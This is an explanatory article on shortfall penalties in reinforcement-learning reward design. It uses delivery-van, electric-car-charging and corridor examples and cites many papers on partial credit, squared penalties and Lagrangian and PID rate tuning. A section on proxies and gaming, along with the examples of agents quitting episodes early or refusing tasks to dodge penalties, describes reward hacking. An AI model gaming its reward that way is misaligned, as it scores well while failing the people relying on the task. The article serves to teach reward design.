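# Penalties proportional to unfinished work in reinforcement learning, and how agents game them

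## What a shortfall penalty is

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the scoring rule largely determines what the software learns to do. A shortfall penalty is a common scoring rule that deducts points in proportion to how much of the task remains unfinished. This is nearly the same as awarding points for the finished part, and it has the same weakness. Depending on the details, the software may score best by finishing the task, stopping partway, or making the task look more complete than it is.

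As an example, a program controls a delivery van with ten parcels to deliver in a day. The program is the *agent*. The *state* is everything relevant at a given moment, here the van's location, the parcels still aboard and the time. An *action* is a choice the agent makes, such as which address to drive to next. One working day, from depot to depot, is an *episode*. After each action, the agent receives a number under the scoring rule, called the *reward*, which may be zero or negative.

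The agent's aim is a high total over the day, and this total is the *return*. Many training methods count later rewards for less, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the first step counts for about 0.35. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average return.

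### Penalty and partial credit

Call the amount of work that counts as the whole task the *target*, T, and the amount the agent gets done x. For the van, T is 10. The *shortfall* is max(0, T − x), which is three parcels if the van delivers seven, and zero if it delivers all ten. A *shortfall penalty* deducts a fixed amount λ, the *penalty rate*, for each missing unit:

penalty = λ · max(0, T − x)

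*Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (Ou, Razzaque and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula almost unchanged to a controller for electric-car charging. It measures the share of drivers' requested energy that the chargers deliver and sets the target at 0.8. Below 0.8, the controller loses reward equal to the gap multiplied by a weight. In the paper's worked example, the weight is 50 and the average share delivered is 0.7, so the deduction is 50 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 5. Above 0.8 the deduction is zero, so this term gives the controller no reason to charge the cars further.

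The alternative is to pay the agent for what it completes. *Partial credit* is the share x/T, so seven parcels out of ten earn 0.7. For any x up to T,

x/T = 1 − (T − x)/T

and the right-hand side is 1 minus a shortfall penalty with λ = 1/T. The two rules differ by a constant. At other penalty rates the same algebra gives −λ(T − x) = λx − λT, a payment of λ per parcel minus a fixed sum that has nothing to do with how the agent behaved.

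| Parcels delivered | Shortfall | Penalty at λ = 0.1 | Partial credit | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If every episode includes the constant once, at the same moment, it raises or lowers every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If delivering nine parcels scores higher than delivering seven when a van is penalized for undelivered parcels, it also scores higher when the van is rewarded for delivered ones.

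The constant does matter if the agent can refuse the task. Suppose refusal scores 0 and the agent expects to deliver seven parcels. It accepts under partial credit, where it expects to score 0.7, but refuses under the penalty, where it expects −0.3. Even an agent certain of delivering all ten can only reach 0 under the penalty, so a small fuel charge would make it refuse. *A Decentralised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Same-Day Delivery Problem* (2022) describes a similar choice. Each vehicle accepts or rejects an incoming order, a missed deadline on an accepted order brings a penalty, and an order that every vehicle rejects brings neither penalty nor reward. If the lateness penalty were the only term in such a reward, rejecting everything would be an optimal policy, so the reward also needs a positive term for deliveries.

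A similar problem arises when an agent can leave before the penalty is applied. For example, a simulator might calculate the penalty at six o'clock but end the episode early if the van drives off the map. If the van has three parcels at half past five that it cannot deliver in time, it scores 0 by driving off the map and −0.3 by staying on the road. If the simulator instead gave partial credit at six, the van would lose 0.7 by leaving. Discounting creates a milder version of the problem, since an agent that controls the length of its episode can shrink a penalty by postponing it.

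### Why not simply pay for success?

If the designer wants all ten parcels delivered, the obvious reward is 1 for ten and 0 for anything less. This *all-or-nothing reward*, or binary reward, is hard to misread, but training needs differences between attempts. If every attempt scores 0, the training procedure has no basis for reinforcing one behaviour over another. Researchers call a reward that is rarely nonzero *sparse*.

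Suppose an untrained van has ten parcels to deliver each day and an even chance of delivering each one on time, independently of the others. It delivers all ten on time about once in 1,024 days. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the chance that every day in a batch of eight training days scores 0 is over 99%. Under partial credit, the same eight days would almost certainly show different scores, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, so the training procedure could favour whatever the van did on the better days.

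The problem is easy to see in language models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method that samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. A penalty and the matching partial credit differ only by a constant, which the subtraction removes, so they produce identical updates here. When all the answers in a group fail, each one's reward equals the average, and the group contributes nothing to training. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reported that 74% of groups gave no learning signal and 83% of individual attempts earned zero reward during training on MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems.

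A pass mark can also discard a lot of information about quality. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared pass/fail and graded rewards for a model's medical answers, which were scored against lists of criteria. Under pass/fail, only 21 of 6,000 answers received a non-zero reward. An answer that scored 0.92 on the criteria got the same zero as a worthless one. Graded rewards gave a non-zero score to 62.2% of answers. That figure measures how often training had a non-zero reward to learn from, not how good the answers became, though answers are unlikely to improve without such rewards.

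How much this matters depends on how often the agent succeeds before training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models on puzzles, rewarding only success. That reward was sufficient on mazes, which the untrained model already solved fairly often. The untrained model almost never solved Sokoban (pushing boxes) or FlowFree (joining coloured dots), so the reward gave little useful signal on those puzzles.

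Partial credit helps an agent learn only if the agent can complete some of the parts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run with a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in software repositories. When the run stopped at step 146, the model had not learned to fix any new bugs. Only about 5% of attempts had passed any test, so credit per passed test would have rewarded only those attempts. The run was also limited by having only about 280 practice tasks and a final reward that did not show which of the roughly ten commands in an attempt had helped.

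Credit for getting closer to a goal doesn't replace the reward for reaching it, either. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) trained a simulated human body to react to a signal by pressing the right button. Every version without a completion bonus failed. The bonus alone also failed, but adding a reward based on distance to the target led to completion. Guidance can take forms other than partial credit. The same study cites earlier work in which a simulated arm learned to point using only a completion bonus, mostly because the training adapted the target's size to the arm's progress.

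### Two reasons to pay for a part

So far, partial credit has been a way to help the agent learn. A designer who wants ten parcels delivered rewards the agent for delivering seven because an agent that can deliver seven is more likely to stumble on delivering all ten. But the designer might also reward seven deliveries because they have some value in themselves. People often conflate these two reasons, but they call for different rewards.

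Suppose the van can take a safe route that always delivers nine of its ten parcels, or a risky one that delivers all ten half the time and only six otherwise. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the risky route is better, averaging 0.5 against the safe route's 0. Under partial credit, the safe route is better, earning 0.9 against the risky route's average of 0.8. This is an improvement if the parcels are groceries for ten households, since nine households get dinner instead of an average of eight. But if the parcels are ten components of one machine that needs all of them to run, partial credit trains the van to take the route that never delivers a complete machine.

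*Reward shaping* usually means adding rewards or penalties to speed up learning. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a change that helps learning without altering the optimal policy, and distinguishes it from reward engineering, which is the creation of the reward function itself. By that definition, the reward for nine machine parts isn't shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that potential-based shaping, which bases added rewards on changes in a score assigned to each state, always leaves the best policies unchanged. A reward for the share of parcels delivered by evening has no such guarantee.

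Some designers say which purpose they intend. *HetGPS* (2026), another system for charging electric cars, includes a continuous term for how ready each car is before it leaves. The paper states that this term is part of the task reward, not potential-based shaping. That makes sense because a battery somewhat short of its target will still get most drivers home.

*VH-GPO* (2026), by contrast, trains a language model with an all-or-nothing reward. The model shops in WebShop, a simulated online store whose built-in score gives partial credit for a product that matches some of the shopper's requests. The experimenters keep that score for evaluation, but in training the reward is 10 for a purchase that matches every request and 0 for any other. They can therefore report how close the model came without rewarding it for partial matches. The drawback is a sparser reward, which is why other designers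 use partial credit.

### Proxies and gaming

The designer of the delivery van wants customers to have their parcels. The reward function has no access to that, so it uses something a computer can count, such as the number of parcels the van has scanned as delivered. A measured quantity that stands in for what the designer wants is a *proxy*. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a reward function that only approximates them.

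*Gaming*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated reward while missing the intended task. In an everyday example from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a student who earns marks for correct homework copies a classmate's answers and gets the marks without learning the material. The van would be gaming its reward if it scanned all ten parcels and left them at the first address. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a flawed task specification rather than a failure of learning. They add that a better learning algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

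Partial credit gives the agent more ways to earn reward, and some of them may be easier than the designer expected. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general drawback of reward shaping, since every component a designer adds gives the policy something new to exploit. However, an agent that leaves a task unfinished is not always gaming its reward. An agent that routes a grocery van to nine households and skips the tenth because it is two hours away may be doing exactly what the van's owner would want.

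### Four design choices

Two charging controllers can both be penalised in proportion to how much charge a battery lacks and still learn quite different behaviour, depending on four choices their designers make.

If the penalty per unit of unfinished work is low, an agent may get more reward by accepting the penalty than by finishing. *Definition and evaluation of model-free coordination of electrical vehicle charging* (2018) addresses this by making the penalty factor large enough to ensure that every car finishes charging. The penalty also does not have to be linear. *Forecasting what Matters* (2026) combines a fixed penalty for any car that leaves without a full battery with a term that grows as the square of the missing energy.

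Designs differ in when they apply the penalty. *Forecasting what Matters* applies it only at departure. The 2018 controller incurs it earlier, once a car has less time left at the charger than it needs to finish charging. A designer can also penalize the remaining shortfall at every step, or reward each bit of progress as it happens.

The van's progress can be measured in parcels, but many tasks have no such natural unit. A designer may instead measure the distance between a hand and a button, the share of tests that a program passes, or the number of required actions in an agent's record. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains language models to use software tools, counts required actions. An incomplete attempt earns a reward of at most 0.3, in proportion to the required actions it matched. Without this partial reward, 38% of the training tasks showed no variation in reward.

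*CrossEnv* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks across several software environments, scores them by adding up weighted checks. An agent that starts with no checks passed and reaches 90% by weight earns 0.765 if it breaks no rules and makes no invalid moves. Passing every check with a valid final answer earns between 0.95 and 1. WebShop adds up the matching attributes, options and price, then multiplies the result by how well the type of product fits the request. A blue cotton tablecloth for $20 matches most of a request for a blue cotton shirt under $30, but its total score is zero if its type score is zero.

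## How the size and curve of the penalty decide where the agent stops

So far, the van has lost almost no reward by delivering parcels. Real work uses fuel, time or battery charge, and reward functions usually include a deduction for these. The agent then has to weigh the deduction for delivering each further parcel against the penalty for leaving it behind.

### The stopping rule

Suppose parcel k costs cₖ points to deliver. A van that delivers x of its T parcels loses

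c₁ + c₂ + … + cₓ + λ(T − x)

Delivering one more parcel adds cₓ₊₁ to this sum and subtracts λ. If the van delivers parcels in increasing order of c, the optimal policy is to keep delivering while cₓ₊₁ is less than λ and stop once it is greater.

Suppose the van loses 1 point for delivering the first parcel, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10 for the tenth. With a penalty of λ = 6.5 for each undelivered parcel, the van delivers six parcels and leaves four. It loses 21 points in delivery deductions and 26 in penalties, 47 in total. It would lose 47.5 by stopping at five or going on to seven, and 55 by delivering all ten. The van delivers the tenth parcel only if λ is above 10.

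Raising the target doesn't make the van deliver more parcels. If the depot loads twenty, and delivering the extra ones would take even more points off the van's score, the van still delivers six and its score drops by 65 points. To get more parcels delivered, the designer has to raise the penalty rate.

The van may be right to leave four parcels behind. If an undelivered parcel does 6.5 points of harm, using 7 points to deliver it is a waste. But the designer may have wanted all ten delivered and set the penalty at 6.5 points per parcel because the average delivery takes only 5.5. That penalty is too low, because it has to exceed the points needed for the hardest delivery.

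### One fine for any shortfall

The designer could instead charge a single fine whenever the van leaves anything undelivered, whether one parcel or ten. Delivering only some of the parcels is then pointless, because the van bears the cost of those deliveries and still incurs the whole fine. It therefore delivers either everything, at a cost of 55, or nothing. With a fine of 65 it delivers all ten parcels, and with a fine of 45 it delivers none.

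A van that delivers nothing loses the same 65 or 45 points under a proportional penalty with λ = 6.5 or λ = 4.5, but the two kinds of penalty lead to different results:

| Penalty for delivering nothing | Proportional penalty | Single fine |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 delivered, total loss 37 | 0 delivered, total loss 45 |
| 65 | 6 delivered, total loss 47 | 10 delivered, total loss 55 |

If the designer can set a large enough penalty, a single fine can be smaller than a proportional penalty and still get the whole job done. The fine only has to exceed the 55 points the van loses by doing the whole job. The proportional penalty has to exceed 10 points on every parcel, so an idle van must stand to lose more than 100. But if the single fine is slightly too small, the van delivers nothing. The single fine also has the same training problem as the all-or-nothing reward.

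The proportional penalty can also lead the agent to do all of the work or none of it. If each delivery subtracts 5.5 points from the score, the van delivers all ten parcels at λ = 6.5 and none at λ = 4.5. At λ = 5.5, every number of deliveries gives the same score, so no penalty rate reliably produces six deliveries.

The same happens if costs fall as the van works. Suppose the first address is a long drive away and the rest are close together, so that the first parcel costs 10 points, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. At λ = 6.5, the first parcel isn't worth delivering on its own, but delivering all ten costs 55 points and avoids 65 in penalties. The stopping rule therefore gives the wrong answer, and the van has to compare whole plans. The best plan is to deliver everything if λ is above 5.5 and nothing if it is below. Training may still miss the better plan at λ = 6.5, because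 the van's score falls by 8 points over the first four parcels before it begins to rise, and a method that improves the policy in small steps could settle on delivering nothing.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a version of this result for training in general. In their example, a designer wants to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit, and so minimises cos x + c · sin x for a fixed c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is far lower than it needs to be. The right answer lies between these two points, and no value of c puts the minimum there.

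Their criticism doesn't cover penalties imposed only for violations, which they explicitly exempt. To see why, suppose the van's cost per parcel falls from 10 points to 1 and the designer wants exactly seven parcels delivered. An uncapped reward of λ per parcel produces either zero or ten deliveries. A shortfall penalty with T = 7 falls to zero at seven parcels. Delivering those seven costs 49 points in total, so any λ above 7 gets exactly seven delivered.

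### Squared penalties leave a gap

Designers often square the shortfall, so that the penalty is k · s² for a shortfall of s. Squaring makes large shortfalls very expensive and small ones very cheap. Removing a little more of the shortfall saves 2ks per unit, and this saving shrinks towards zero as the agent approaches the target. If work near the target costs c per unit, the agent stops when the two are equal:

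s = c / (2k)

For example, a charging station pays 30 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity and aims to fill a car's battery. Under a squared penalty with k = 0.05 dollars, it stops 3 kilowatt-hours short. Multiplying k by ten reduces the gap to 0.3 kilowatt-hours, and multiplying by ten again reduces it to 0.03. No finite k closes the gap, but a linear penalty of 31 cents per missing kilowatt-hour does. The formula assumes that the agent can divide its work as finely as it likes. A van can't deliver a tenth of a parcel, so a large enough squared penalty will make it deliver the last one.

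Adding a fixed fine to the squared penalty can also make the agent finish the work. *Forecasting what Matters*, described earlier, uses this combination for cars that leave without a full battery. At k = 0.05, the last 3 kilowatt-hours cost 90 cents and reduce the squared penalty by 45 cents, so any fixed fine above 45 cents makes them worth buying.

Squared penalties remain popular because they are smooth. A linear penalty has a kink at the target, where its slope jumps from λ to zero, which complicates many proofs about training. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use a squared penalty to make an agent explore widely without breaking a limit. They prove that training reaches a policy whose violation is, on average, below any tolerance the designer chooses. For problems that are not smooth themselves, they find the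 linear form easier to analyse.

A squared penalty can leave a gap even when the optimal policy has none. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) trained a simulated car to follow another at a set distance, with a penalty applied every tenth of a second. The agent trained on squared penalties settled 0.27 metres from the correct distance, while the one trained on absolute values settled 0.0029 metres from it. A numerical optimiser solving the same problem directly left practically no gap under either penalty, because the car in front drove at constant speed and holding the correct distance required no further effort.

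The squared penalty was probably too small near the target to guide learning well. With the weights in the paper, the penalty for an error of 0.27 metres is about 0.0001 points per step if squared and 0.006 if not, which is more than fifty times as large. However, the absolute-value penalty made the ride jerkier. Wang and colleagues kept the squared penalty and added another for accumulated error, which reduced the gap to less than a centimetre. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance penalty's curve, because the experimenters also switched the penalties for acceleration and jerkiness from squares to absolute values.

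### When a linear penalty is exact

A penalty is *exact* if some finite rate gives the same best policies as imposing the requirement outright. Much of the research on exact penalties comes from safe reinforcement learning, where an agent has to earn reward while keeping a quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. That quantity can also be a shortfall in completed work.

In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) present P3O, an algorithm that deducts κ · max(0, average cost − limit) from its objective. They prove an exact-penalty theorem, which states that the penalised problem P3O solves at each update has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least as large as the largest *Lagrange multiplier* at the optimum.

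The Lagrange multiplier measures how much the best achievable score would improve per unit of the requirement removed, if the designer relaxed it slightly. For the van with rising costs, relaxing the requirement from ten parcels to nine saves 10 points, so the multiplier is 10, which is also the threshold from the stopping rule.

The proof is short. Call the multiplier m, and let s be the amount by which some policy misses the requirement. The proof assumes that missing the requirement never gains a policy more than m per unit:

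score of the policy ≤ best score that meets the requirement + m · s

The penalty deducts κ · s from the left-hand side. If κ is larger than m, a policy that misses the requirement scores below the best one that meets it. The theorem also allows κ to equal m, but the rate has to be strictly above the multiplier to guarantee that every best policy meets the requirement. At λ = 10, the van loses 55 points whether it delivers nine parcels or ten, so both are best policies for the penalised problem, though only one meets the requirement.

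The proof's assumption is strong because it covers every policy the agent could adopt, however different from the best one. With falling costs, relaxing the requirement from ten parcels to nine saves just 1 point, which suggests a multiplier of 1. But abandoning all the deliveries saves 55 points, or 5.5 per parcel, so at λ = 2 the van delivers nothing.

Letting the agent randomise between whole plans solves this problem. If the requirement limits the average shortfall to one parcel a day, the van can stay at the depot one day in ten and save an average of 5.5 points a day. The multiplier is then 5.5, which is the correct threshold. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a general result of this kind for limits on long-run averages. The result covers the full set of randomised policies, but a neural network of limited size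 may not be able to represent the necessary ones.

The 2018 car-charging controller described earlier used a penalty factor large enough to ensure that every car finished charging. Such a large rate is riskier for a learning agent, which works from estimates. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error in their agent's estimates grows in proportion to κ, so they either raise κ gradually up to a maximum or put rewards and costs on a standard scale so that one fixed κ works across different tasks.

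### Aiming when the outcome is uncertain

A charging station may lack information on how much electricity a driver will need. If it supplies too little, the driver is stranded, and if it supplies too much, some of the charge goes unused. Economists call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

Let each missing unit cost p and each surplus unit cost h. One more unit saves p if it turns out to be needed and costs h if it doesn't. The station should keep adding units until the two balance, which happens at the amount that covers the driver's need with probability

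p / (p + h)

With p = 9 and h = 1, this is the 90th percentile. If the need is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 40 kilowatt-hours, the station should supply 38, which is 8 more than the average driver needs. At that point, another kilowatt-hour has a 10% chance of saving 9 points and a 90% chance of losing 1, so it gains nothing on average.

By the same reasoning, when the target is fixed but the result is uncertain, the agent aims high enough to fall short only one time in ten. If surplus carries no penalty but each unit of work reduces the reward by c, the agent aims for a probability of falling short equal to c/λ, so doubling the penalty rate λ halves that probability. A finite penalty rate usually can't make the agent certain to meet the target unless some amount of work guarantees success.

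A shortfall penalty is flat above the target, so an agent that knows exactly what its work will achieve stops there, since doing more takes effort and earns nothing. An uncertain agent aims higher in case it falls short. The penalty used by Ou and colleagues disappears once cars have received 80% of the requested energy, but a controller unsure of reaching 80% would still have a reason to aim above it.

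If extra work doesn't lower the agent's score, the flat region places no limit on this safety margin. The station would supply 40 kilowatt-hours every time, and more if it couldn't rule out a driver who needed more. For the same reason, limiting the reward doesn't limit the effort an agent puts into securing it. An agent with a 99% chance of reaching its target can still improve its average score by raising the chance to 99.9%, even if the extra precautions are expensive for someone else. Penalizing the surplus or the precautions gives the agent a reason to stop.

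### Which gambles the agent takes

An agent may also have to choose between a reliable result and a risky one. In 1977 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a family of risk measures that count only results below a target:

risk = average of max(0, T − x)^α

The exponent α controls how heavily large shortfalls count in the measure. At α = 1, the measure is the average shortfall, so a proportional penalty is λ times this measure. At α = 2, it is the average squared shortfall. As α approaches 0, shortfalls of every size count equally, and the measure becomes the probability of missing the target, which corresponds to the single fine.

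Suppose the target is ten parcels and the van can choose between a route that always delivers eight and one that delivers ten or four with equal probability. The table gives the average penalty at a rate of 1 for these two routes and for a less risky route that delivers ten or six.

| Penalty | Always 8 | 10 or 4 | 10 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine (α near 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional (α = 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
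| Squared (α = 2) | 4 | 18 | 8 |

The proportional penalty makes the certain eight a better choice than the gamble between ten and four, while the single fine makes the gamble better, as with the safe and risky routes earlier. The better choice switches at an α of about 0.63 on Fishburn's scale.

Below the target, only the average number of parcels delivered matters under the proportional penalty, so it does not make agents cautious. The certain route wins because it delivers more parcels on average, eight against seven. The gamble between ten and six also averages eight, so its expected penalty is the same as the certain route's. An agent that should avoid occasional disasters needs a penalty that grows faster than the shortfall, such as the squared one.

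The proportional penalty does discourage gambles that could land on either side of the target, because extra deliveries on a good day don't offset the shortfall on a bad one. If the target is ten, delivering exactly ten has no shortfall, while an even chance of eight or twelve has an average shortfall of one, although both average ten deliveries.

### Adjusting the penalty rate during training

Choosing λ is easy in the van example because the costs are known. In practice, the designer usually knows the desired result and has to find the rate that produces it by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. They also note that a rate that works for one task often fails on another, because its effect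 depends on the scale of everything else in the objective. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that results on eight safety tasks were highly sensitive to λ.

*Lagrangian methods* adjust the rate during training instead. The designer sets a limit d on the average shortfall, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the rate:

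new λ = max(0, old λ + η · (shortfall − d))

Here η is a step size. The rate rises if the shortfall exceeds the limit and falls if the shortfall is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". A limit on the length of a language model's answer works the same way, except that the penalty is for excess words instead of missing work.

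If the van with rising costs is allowed a shortfall of four parcels, with the penalty rate λ starting at 0 and η = 0.45, it delivers nothing at first. The rate rises to 2.7, and the van delivers two parcels. The rate then climbs to 4.5, 5.4, 5.85 and 6.3, where it stops changing because the van delivers six parcels and its shortfall equals the limit. The designer doesn't need to know what each parcel costs to deliver, because the updates find the rate from the shortfall alone.

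There is some evidence that learning λ helps in practice. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compared a learned λ with fixed ones for keeping temperatures within limits, and the learned λ led to the fewest and smallest violations. Small fixed rates of 0.1 and 0.2 led to heavy violations, as the stopping rule predicts when the rate is too low. We can therefore learn little from those runs about how a well-chosen fixed rate would have done.

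### Why adjustable rates oscillate

The van in that example adopts the best policy for each new rate immediately. A neural network needs many updates to adapt, and the rate λ keeps rising in the meantime. By the time the agent meets the limit, the rate is too high, and the agent is overcautious until enough rounds within the limit have brought the rate down. Once the rate has fallen too far, the violations return.

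Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the problem using control theory. The standard update adds up all past violations, which is what engineers call integral control. A thermostat that set its heater according to the total of past cold would also overshoot. Their solution is to use all three terms of a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. With e for the amount by which the shortfall exceeds its limit, the rate becomes

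λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (latest increase in e))

The first term responds immediately to the current violation. The sum keeps the rate up after the violation has ended. The last term raises the rate further while the shortfall is growing. It is zero when the shortfall is shrinking, so it never lowers the rate. Stooke and colleagues found that the extra terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations on a simulated robot task where the standard method oscillated throughout training.

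This framework gives another explanation for the gap left by squared penalties. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) note that a squared penalty is equivalent to using the proportional term alone. The effective penalty rate is proportional to the current violation, so it falls to zero as the violation does, and some violation has to remain to keep the agent working.

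Peng and colleagues also describe why an excessive rate can take so long to come down. Suppose the agent has to be safe 99.9% of the time. A single round at 50% safety adds 0.499 to the running sum. A perfectly safe round removes only 0.001, so it takes 499 of them to undo the bad one. They therefore slow or pause the sum while violations are large.

A shortfall can't be negative, so if the designer sets the limit on the average shortfall at zero, the standard update can raise the penalty rate λ but never lower it. Every failure early in training permanently increases the rate, even if the agent later completes every task. Allowing a small average shortfall lets the rate come down again, though slowly.

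PID control has its own settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tested several values of K_D on CarPush, a task with a simulated car. The agent violated its limit 50.55% of the time with K_D = 1 and 99.80% of the time with K_D = 0.001. On a related task, CarButton, the violation rate stayed above 99% at every reported value, so adjusting K_D alone did not solve the problem. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID updates on a task with several limits at once and found that only a narrow range of settings kept the agent steadily near the limits. Both papers propose competing methods, so the researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in PID control.

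Newer methods try to correct violations before λ has fully adjusted. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a squared penalty that applies only while the agent is over its limit and is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. The method keeps the adjustable λ, so the squared term doesn't have to eliminate the remaining violation by itself.

Fixed linear penalties can still compete with adjustable ones. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated robot earned reward for moving in a wide circle but had to keep its average cost below 50. P3O, which uses a fixed linear penalty, earned a reward of about 254 at a cost of 46. A standard Lagrangian method, which adjusts its penalty during training, was much more cautious than necessary and earned 190 at a cost of 28. On another task with a limit of 0.5, P3O averaged 0.51. The exact-penalty theorem describes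 the ideal solution and doesn't guarantee that every training run will stay within the limit.

### Limits on the average shortfall

Most of these methods limit the shortfall averaged over many episodes. If the limit is one parcel a day, the van can meet it by delivering nine of its ten parcels every day, or by delivering all ten on nine days and none on the tenth.

Which is better depends on how the cost changes from parcel to parcel. If it rises steadily from 1 point for the first parcel to 10 for the last, nine deliveries a day cost 45 points, while the mixture averages 49.5. If it falls from 10 to 1 instead, nine deliveries cost 54 points and the mixture still averages 49.5, so the best policy is to deliver nothing one day in ten and everything on the other nine. This policy meets the stated limit exactly, but it may be very different from what the designer intended.

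No fixed λ reliably produces this mixture, because with falling costs the van makes all ten deliveries when λ is above 5.5 and none when it is below. An adjustable λ produces the mixture by moving back and forth across 5.5. Each day with ten deliveries lowers λ a little, and each day with none raises it nine times as much, so the van has about nine full days for every empty one. The average is correct, but if training stops on an empty day, the final policy makes no deliveries.

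Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show how fixed weights can fail, using an agent that moves between three locations. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much as possible at a third location between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each location solves the problem. With fixed weights on the two sites, the agent either stays at one of them forever or spends half its time at the middle location. At the single setting where the weights balance, every policy earns the same reward, so maximizing reward doesn't lead the agent to the solution.

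Adjusting the weights makes the agent alternate between extremes, so it meets the requirements only on average over time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the weights after training, and they train the policy to take the current weights as an input, so that an agent that has neglected one site switches to visiting it. Averaging all the policies from training would also work in principle, but storing them is impractical when they are neural networks. Wolf and colleagues similarly object to guarantees about the average over training, because a round well within the limit can cancel out one that breaks it.

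The penalty also depends on whether the algorithm calculates the shortfall before or after averaging. P3O averages first and then penalises any excess over the limit. If a van with a target of ten parcels a day delivers twelve on half its days and eight on the others, its average is ten and the penalty is zero. Calculating each day's shortfall before averaging gives an average shortfall of one parcel. This prevents surpluses from cancelling out shortfalls, although a limit on the average shortfall still allows complete failures on some days.

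A designer who cares about each episode can limit how often the agent falls short. Peng and colleagues recommend this *chance constraint* for safety, because an agent held only to an expected limit may exceed it about half the time. Requiring all ten parcels on at least 95% of days would rule out both the van's one empty day in ten and delivering nine parcels every day, but the van could still deliver nothing on the remaining 5%.

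## Charging at the end, at every step, or for progress

The van in the earlier examples lost points for undelivered parcels only at the end of the day. Penalizing unfinished work at every step, or rewarding progress instead, can change which policy is best, even at the same penalty rate.

As an example, an agent starts in a corridor, ten steps from a goal and next to an exit. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or leaves through the exit. The shortfall is the number of steps left to the goal, λ is 1, and rewards are undiscounted unless a value of γ is given.

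If the agent receives the penalty only once, at the end, the penalty is 0 for walking to the goal and 10 for leaving, so the best policy is to walk. The agent has no reason to hurry, since the penalty is still 0 if it wanders for an hour first. Discounting doesn't change this, because a discounted penalty of 0 is still 0.

To make the agent faster, the designer might penalize it at every step by the distance remaining when the step begins. Walking to the goal then brings a total penalty of 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. Going through the exit takes one step and brings a penalty of 10, so the best policy is to leave at once.

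### Why a higher penalty rate doesn't help

Raising λ to 2 widens the gap, because the total penalty becomes 110 for walking and 20 for leaving. To make walking the better choice at λ = 1, the designer has to add either a penalty above 45 for leaving or a bonus above 45 for reaching the goal. For a corridor of n steps, the added amount has to exceed n(n − 1)/2, which is 190 for twenty steps, so a penalty that works in a short corridor can fail in a longer one.

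The agent's starting position also affects whether it goes to the goal. An agent placed three steps along the corridor walks on to the goal, because the total penalty is 28 that way and 34 if it goes back to the exit. An agent placed two steps along turns back, because the penalty is 36 for going to the goal and 27 for going to the exit. A designer who tested the agent only from the middle of the corridor would see nothing wrong.

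Another solution is to keep applying the penalty after the agent has left. If every episode lasts twenty steps and an agent that has left still receives a penalty of 10 per step, leaving results in a total penalty of 200. The per-step penalty then discourages delay, as the designer intended, because waiting five steps before setting off adds 50 to the total. Controllers that charge electric cars often can't end a session to avoid the penalty anyway, because the driver decides when the car leaves.

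### Survival bias and termination bias

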